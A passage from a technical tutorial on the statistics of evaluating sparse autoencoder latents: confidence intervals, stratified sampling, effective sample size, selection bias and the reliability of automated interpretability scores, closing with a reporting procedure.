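The usual margin, also called the Wald interval, works badly in small samples and near 0% or 100%. If all ten contexts in a sample contain the concept, it has zero width. The trouble is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p. Solving that condition for p gives

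[p̂ + z² / 2n ± z × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n), with z = 1.96

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate that would produce a result at least as low 2.5% of the time.

| Contexts with the concept | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
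|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% | 24–76% | 19–81% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 6 of 20 | 10–50% | 15–52% | 12–54% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 83–100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21–39% | 22–40% | 21–40% |

*Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. It finds that normal-approximation (Wald) intervals contain the true value too rarely in small samples, while exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice matters less with a few hundred examples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that identifies 264 of 300 known instances, a recall of 88%. The Wald interval is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

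If all n contexts contain the concept, a one-sided limit is more useful. The lowest precision compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This limit is 86% for 20 contexts, 95% for 59 and 99% for 299. It holds only if the contexts are sampled at random, not if they are chosen for having the strongest activations.

### Sample sizes for recall

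The same formula applies to recall, but n counts only contexts that contain the concept. If recall is near 60%, a margin of ±10 points requires about 93 of them. A researcher with a complete list of lighthouse contexts can draw 93 at random and check whether the latent is active on each. Without a list, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the researcher would have to judge about 930,000 uniformly drawn contexts to find that many. A margin of ±5 points would require judging about 3.7 million. A good classifier can greatly reduce the number of contexts the researcher has to judge.

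Some fields have complete lists of where a feature occurs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents of a model that predicts protein structures, using a database that marks known features of each protein. One latent responded to a three-amino-acid motif and was active on nine of the motif's 23 occurrences in their corpus. The recall of 39% is exact for that corpus, but as an estimate for similar proteins elsewhere, it has a Wilson interval of 22% to 59%.

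### Dividing the sample among strata

A quantile-stratified sample can be smaller than a random one for the same margin. It is a case of proportional allocation, in which each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the population. The variance then depends only on the variation within tenths:

variance = Σ W_h × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n

Here W_h is stratum h's share of the active contexts and p_h is its precision. The weighted average of p_h × (1 − p_h) across the lighthouse latent's tenths is 0.097, compared with 0.21 for the active contexts as a whole. A margin of ±10 points therefore takes 38 contexts instead of 81.

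Neyman allocation goes further and takes more contexts from strata where the verdicts vary most:

n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

Out of 100 judgements on the lighthouse latent, this rule assigns 19 to the third tenth, where half the contexts contain lighthouses, and four to each of the two weakest tenths. It assigns none to the strongest tenth, where every context contains a lighthouse.

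| Allocation | ±10 points | ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all active contexts | 81 | 323 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 38 | 149 |
| Neyman | 27 | 108 |

Nobody knows p_h in advance, so Neyman allocation requires a small pilot sample. A pilot of five contexts from the second tenth would contain only lighthouses about a third of the time, and the formula would then assign that tenth no further contexts. Every stratum should therefore get a minimum number of contexts. The estimate also needs sampling weights. For precision, the extra saving is usually too small to justify the trouble.

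Neyman allocation matters more for recall, where the strata differ enormously in size. For a rare concept, √(p × (1 − p)) is almost the same as √p, so sampling in proportion to the square root of a classifier's score is nearly equivalent to Neyman allocation. Any stratification also reduces the number of examples needed by more when the strata differ more, and it doesn't reduce the number at all for a latent with the same precision in every tenth.

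### Unequal weights and repeated documents

In the sample of 20 contexts from each of five equal-width activation intervals, the weights ranged from 1 to 80. Its effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is

2,000² / 131,480 = 30

By this formula, the 100 judgements are as informative as 30 random ones. That figure is too low here because most of the heavily weighted contexts are alike in having no lighthouse. The margin calculated from the precision within each interval is ±12.7 points, about what 50 random contexts would give. A hundred random contexts would give ±9 points.

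Repeated documents have a similar effect. Two passages from one history of a lighthouse will usually get the same verdict, so the second adds little. If each document contributes m contexts and the verdicts within a document have correlation ρ, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 100 active contexts come from 20 documents, five from each, and contexts from the same document have a correlation ρ of 0.5, they give as much information as 100 / 3, or about 33, independent contexts. The margin of error for a precision of 30% grows from ±9 to ±16 percentage points. If the five contexts from each document are copies of the same text, as happens with licence notices and page footers, ρ is 1 and the 100 contexts give as much information as 20 independent ones.

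Researchers often account for dependence between examples by resampling whole groups. Jedryszek and Crook resample entire proteins when they calculate intervals for how often latents respond to particular sites, because positions within a protein are not independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models playing games, where repeated trials share a prompt and a history of play. Its intervals for single models were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treat the trials as independent. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, intervals 4.1 times as wide mean that the trials were equivalent to about one-seventeenth as many independent ones.

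### Choosing the best of many latents

A researcher searching for a good lighthouse latent may test thousands and keep the one with the highest score. That score is biased upward even if the test is unbiased for each latent. Suppose 1,000 latents all have a precision of 70% and the researcher reads ten active contexts for each. About 28 of them will score 100%. On new contexts, those 28 will average about 70%. With 100 contexts each, the best of the thousand will still typically score about 84%.

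The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one sample and report its score from another. Researchers can also use a stricter significance level. To be 95% confident that no latent in a thousand passes by luck, they have to divide the 5% error rate by 1,000. Showing a precision of at least 95% then takes 194 contexts without an error, compared with 59 for a latent chosen in advance. The increase is moderate because the number of contexts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of latents.

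In the protein study, Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents with the intruder test, in which guessing succeeds 20% of the time. At the 5% significance level, 61 latents did better than guessing, but about seven would have passed even if none had a recognisable pattern. The researchers instead required an accuracy of 50%, which a guessing judge would reach for at most one in 1,000 latents, and 17 latents met this stricter criterion.

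Choosing a latent for a given concept raises the same problem. For each annotated concept and layer, Jedryszek and Crook also picked the latent with the best F1 score. In a separate analysis of all active latents, they subtracted from each F1 score a baseline calculated with shuffled labels. The baseline shows how much of a score could arise without any real match, but an unbiased F1 estimate for the chosen latent would still need data that wasn't used to choose it.

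### What published tests can tell about one latent

Most published tests use too few examples to give a precise estimate for a single latent. The table covers SAEBench, Tian and colleagues' generated texts, and Paulo and colleagues' detection tests, which used 100 active contexts per latent in one study and 50 in the comparison with transcoders. It also covers Jedryszek and Crook's intruder test, which used 24 to 54 trials per latent, with a median of 42. Each row gives the Wilson interval for a latent that scores 50%, treating the examples as a simple random sample.

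| Examples per latent | 95% interval for a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 4 active sequences (SAEBench) | 15–85% |
| 10 generated texts | 24–76% |
| 24 intruder trials | 31–69% |
| 42 intruder trials | 36–64% |
| 50 active contexts | 37–63% |
| 100 active contexts | 40–60% |

The tests with 50 and 100 active contexts have somewhat smaller margins of error than the table shows, because they take equal numbers from each tenth. For the lighthouse latent, ten contexts from each tenth would give a margin of about ±6 points. There are enough intruder trials to rule out guessing for a latent that scores 50%, but not enough to show that its true accuracy is above the 50% cut-off.

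Studies that use the same benchmark may also divide the examples differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies the SAEBench pipeline with 14 test contexts per latent, but describes them as two of the strongest, ten drawn in proportion to activation and two random ones. The usual description is two of the strongest, two drawn in proportion to activation and ten random ones. The same 14 contexts per latent can therefore include either 12 active examples or four, depending on the study.

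### Scores from repeated draws

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores of individual latents change when a researcher repeats the test. They used autoencoders for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the labels and scored them, except where the experiment called for a different labeller. The researchers varied one choice at a time:

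- the corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code, each with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens
- the draw: five random sets of ten sequences from a latent's 100 strongest, with a new label for each set
- the labeller: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original label and three paraphrases
- the autoencoder: three designs

Every label received scores for simulation, fuzzing, detection (with ten active and ten random sequences) and purity. Purity measures whether the sequences that clearly express the concept also have the highest activations.

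A statistical model then divided the variation among the five choices. The table gives the percentages for Pythia, followed by those for Apertus:

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Labeller | Wording | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
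| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The draw and the corpus together account for most of the variation in three of the four scores, and the design of the autoencoder accounts for very little. (The paper's main text gives the draw's share on Pythia as 59% for simulation and 67% for purity, but its detailed results give 50% and 63%.) The percentages in each row add up to about 100, with no share left for stable differences between latents, so they show how the five choices compare with each other but not how much of a latent's score reflects those stable differences.

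The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. Across the five draws, it was 0.18 for detection on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. For simulation and purity it was slightly below zero, so a latent's score in one draw did not predict its score in the next. Fuzzing had the highest values, 0.35 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus.

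The lists of the ten best latents changed almost completely. Two top-10 lists drawn at random from the 239 Pythia latents would share 0.4 latents on average. The actual overlap was 0.8 times that for simulation, 1.7 times for purity and 2.1 times for detection, so two detection lists shared about one latent. Two fuzzing lists shared about two. When only the wording of the labels changed, two detection lists shared about nine.

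With ten active and ten inactive sequences, detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many latents tie and a top-10 list is partly arbitrary. Within one draw, the Pythia latents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the judge rejected every inactive sequence and had the same probability of recognising an active one for every latent. The test was therefore too small to show whether these latents really differ.

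The simulation scores are harder to explain. Their average over the 239 Pythia latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If examples were drawn independently for each latent, the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. The five draws also rank in the same order for both models. Something must have shifted the scores of all latents within a draw, perhaps because the program picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100. A common shift lowers the intraclass correlation but can't reorder the latents, so the near-chance overlap of the top-10 lists is better evidence that individual scores are unreliable.

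Differences between labels don't seem to be the main reason simulation scores vary. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly identical labels about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

A low intraclass correlation also shows how far to discount an outstanding score. With a correlation of 0.18 and an average of 0.62, a latent that gets 0.75 in one draw should be expected to get

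0.62 + 0.18 × (0.75 − 0.62) = 0.64

in the next. Averaging over several draws helps if their errors are independent. By a standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k draws has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one. Reaching 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good, would take about 14 draws for detection on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

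### Precise averages from imprecise scores

Tests that say little about one latent can still compare whole autoencoders. Suppose a researcher picks L latents at random and judges n examples for each. If the latents' true rates have a standard deviation of τ, and v is the average of p × (1 − p) over the latents, then

variance of the average = (τ² + v / n) / L

Take 500 latents with true rates averaging 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points, which makes v equal to 0.20:

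| Latents | Examples per latent | Total judgements | Margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | ±0.7 points |

With ten examples per latent, the rate for a single latent is uncertain by 25 percentage points or more, but the average across latents is uncertain by only about two points because errors in opposite directions cancel. Testing more latents improves the average far more than testing each one on more examples, because the differences between latents are the larger source of uncertainty.

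This is why Tian and colleagues could show that average sensitivity falls with width using only ten texts per latent. Boggust and colleagues likewise compared labelling methods on 100 latents per layer. The same data are poorly suited to identifying the best or worst latents.

The errors cancel only if they are independent. A judge who is too lenient raises every latent's score, so the average keeps the full bias. The shifts between simulation draws in the study by van der Ben and colleagues were also much larger than the formula allows. A researcher who compared one autoencoder on the best draw with another on the worst would have found a large, spurious difference with narrow error bars.

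### Errors that more examples don't reduce

More examples reduce the error from randomly drawing contexts and from the judge's random mistakes. Random ordering can also turn some systematic errors into random ones. Jedryszek and Crook's judge found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first in the list and 40% when it came last. Because a program shuffled the order, this bias didn't favour particular latents and only added noise, which shrinks with more trials.

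A faulty procedure gives the same wrong answer at any sample size. Pooling equal numbers from equal-width intervals puts the lighthouse latent's precision at 80%, and 10,000 judgements would only narrow the uncertainty around that wrong figure. Jedryszek and Crook found such a fault in their own test when they tried it on latents known to respond to single amino acids, where a competent judge should almost always succeed. The judge succeeded 17% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when limited to 16 tokens per answer, and 97% of the time when allowed 512. They found the cause by using 20 easy cases with known answers, which extra trials would not have revealed.

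The researchers also checked for clues unrelated to the latent. In an earlier design, a program marked random positions in the intruder, while the marks in the other texts clustered around the strongest activation. A rule based only on the positions of the marks found the intruder 80% of the time. After the researchers copied realistic marks into the intruder, the rule found it 20% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

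A large sample from the Pile gives a precise estimate of how a latent behaves on the Pile, but not on other corpora. Measuring the variation between corpora requires samples from several. Rewriting a latent's label also changes the quantity being estimated, so a researcher who wants the precision of a particular label should keep it fixed and draw new test contexts.

### A procedure

For a single latent and a fixed label, the calculations lead to this procedure:

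1. Fix the corpus, context length, activation threshold, judge and written definition of the concept. Remove duplicate documents.
2. Choose the margin and look up the sample size. Decide whether the result will describe one latent or an average over many.
3. Run the model over the corpus, record the highest activation in every context and list the active contexts.
4. Draw equal numbers of active contexts from each tenth of the list. A hundred in total is a reasonable default. Avoid taking several from one document.
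5. Mix in inactive contexts, shuffle everything and hide the activations from the judge. Include some cases with known answers, and have a person check a random part of the verdicts.
6. For recall, draw from a complete list of the concept's instances if a program can make one. Otherwise use a weighted sample in which every inactive context has a chance of selection.
7. Calculate a Wilson interval for simple random samples. For stratified or weighted samples, use the matching variance formula or resample whole documents within strata. Where a stratum contains no instances, add an upper limit from the rule of three.
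8. If the latent or its label was chosen for a high score, discard that score and repeat the test on fresh contexts.
9. Repeat the draw at least once, and repeat the test on a second corpus if the claim extends beyond the first.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that publications report, at a minimum, the corpus, the number of active examples and how they were selected, the number of independent draws, the labelling model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice the chance level.

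To judge an estimate of precision or recall, readers also need the counts behind each percentage, the sampling weights, the interval and the method used to calculate it, the judge's measured error rates, and the number of latents the researcher tried or excluded. For the lighthouse latent, an adequate report would give a precision of 30%, with an interval of 24% to 36%, based on ten contexts from each tenth of the active list. It would also give the estimated recall of 62.5%, with its range of about 2% to 75%, and the counts and weights in each stratum.
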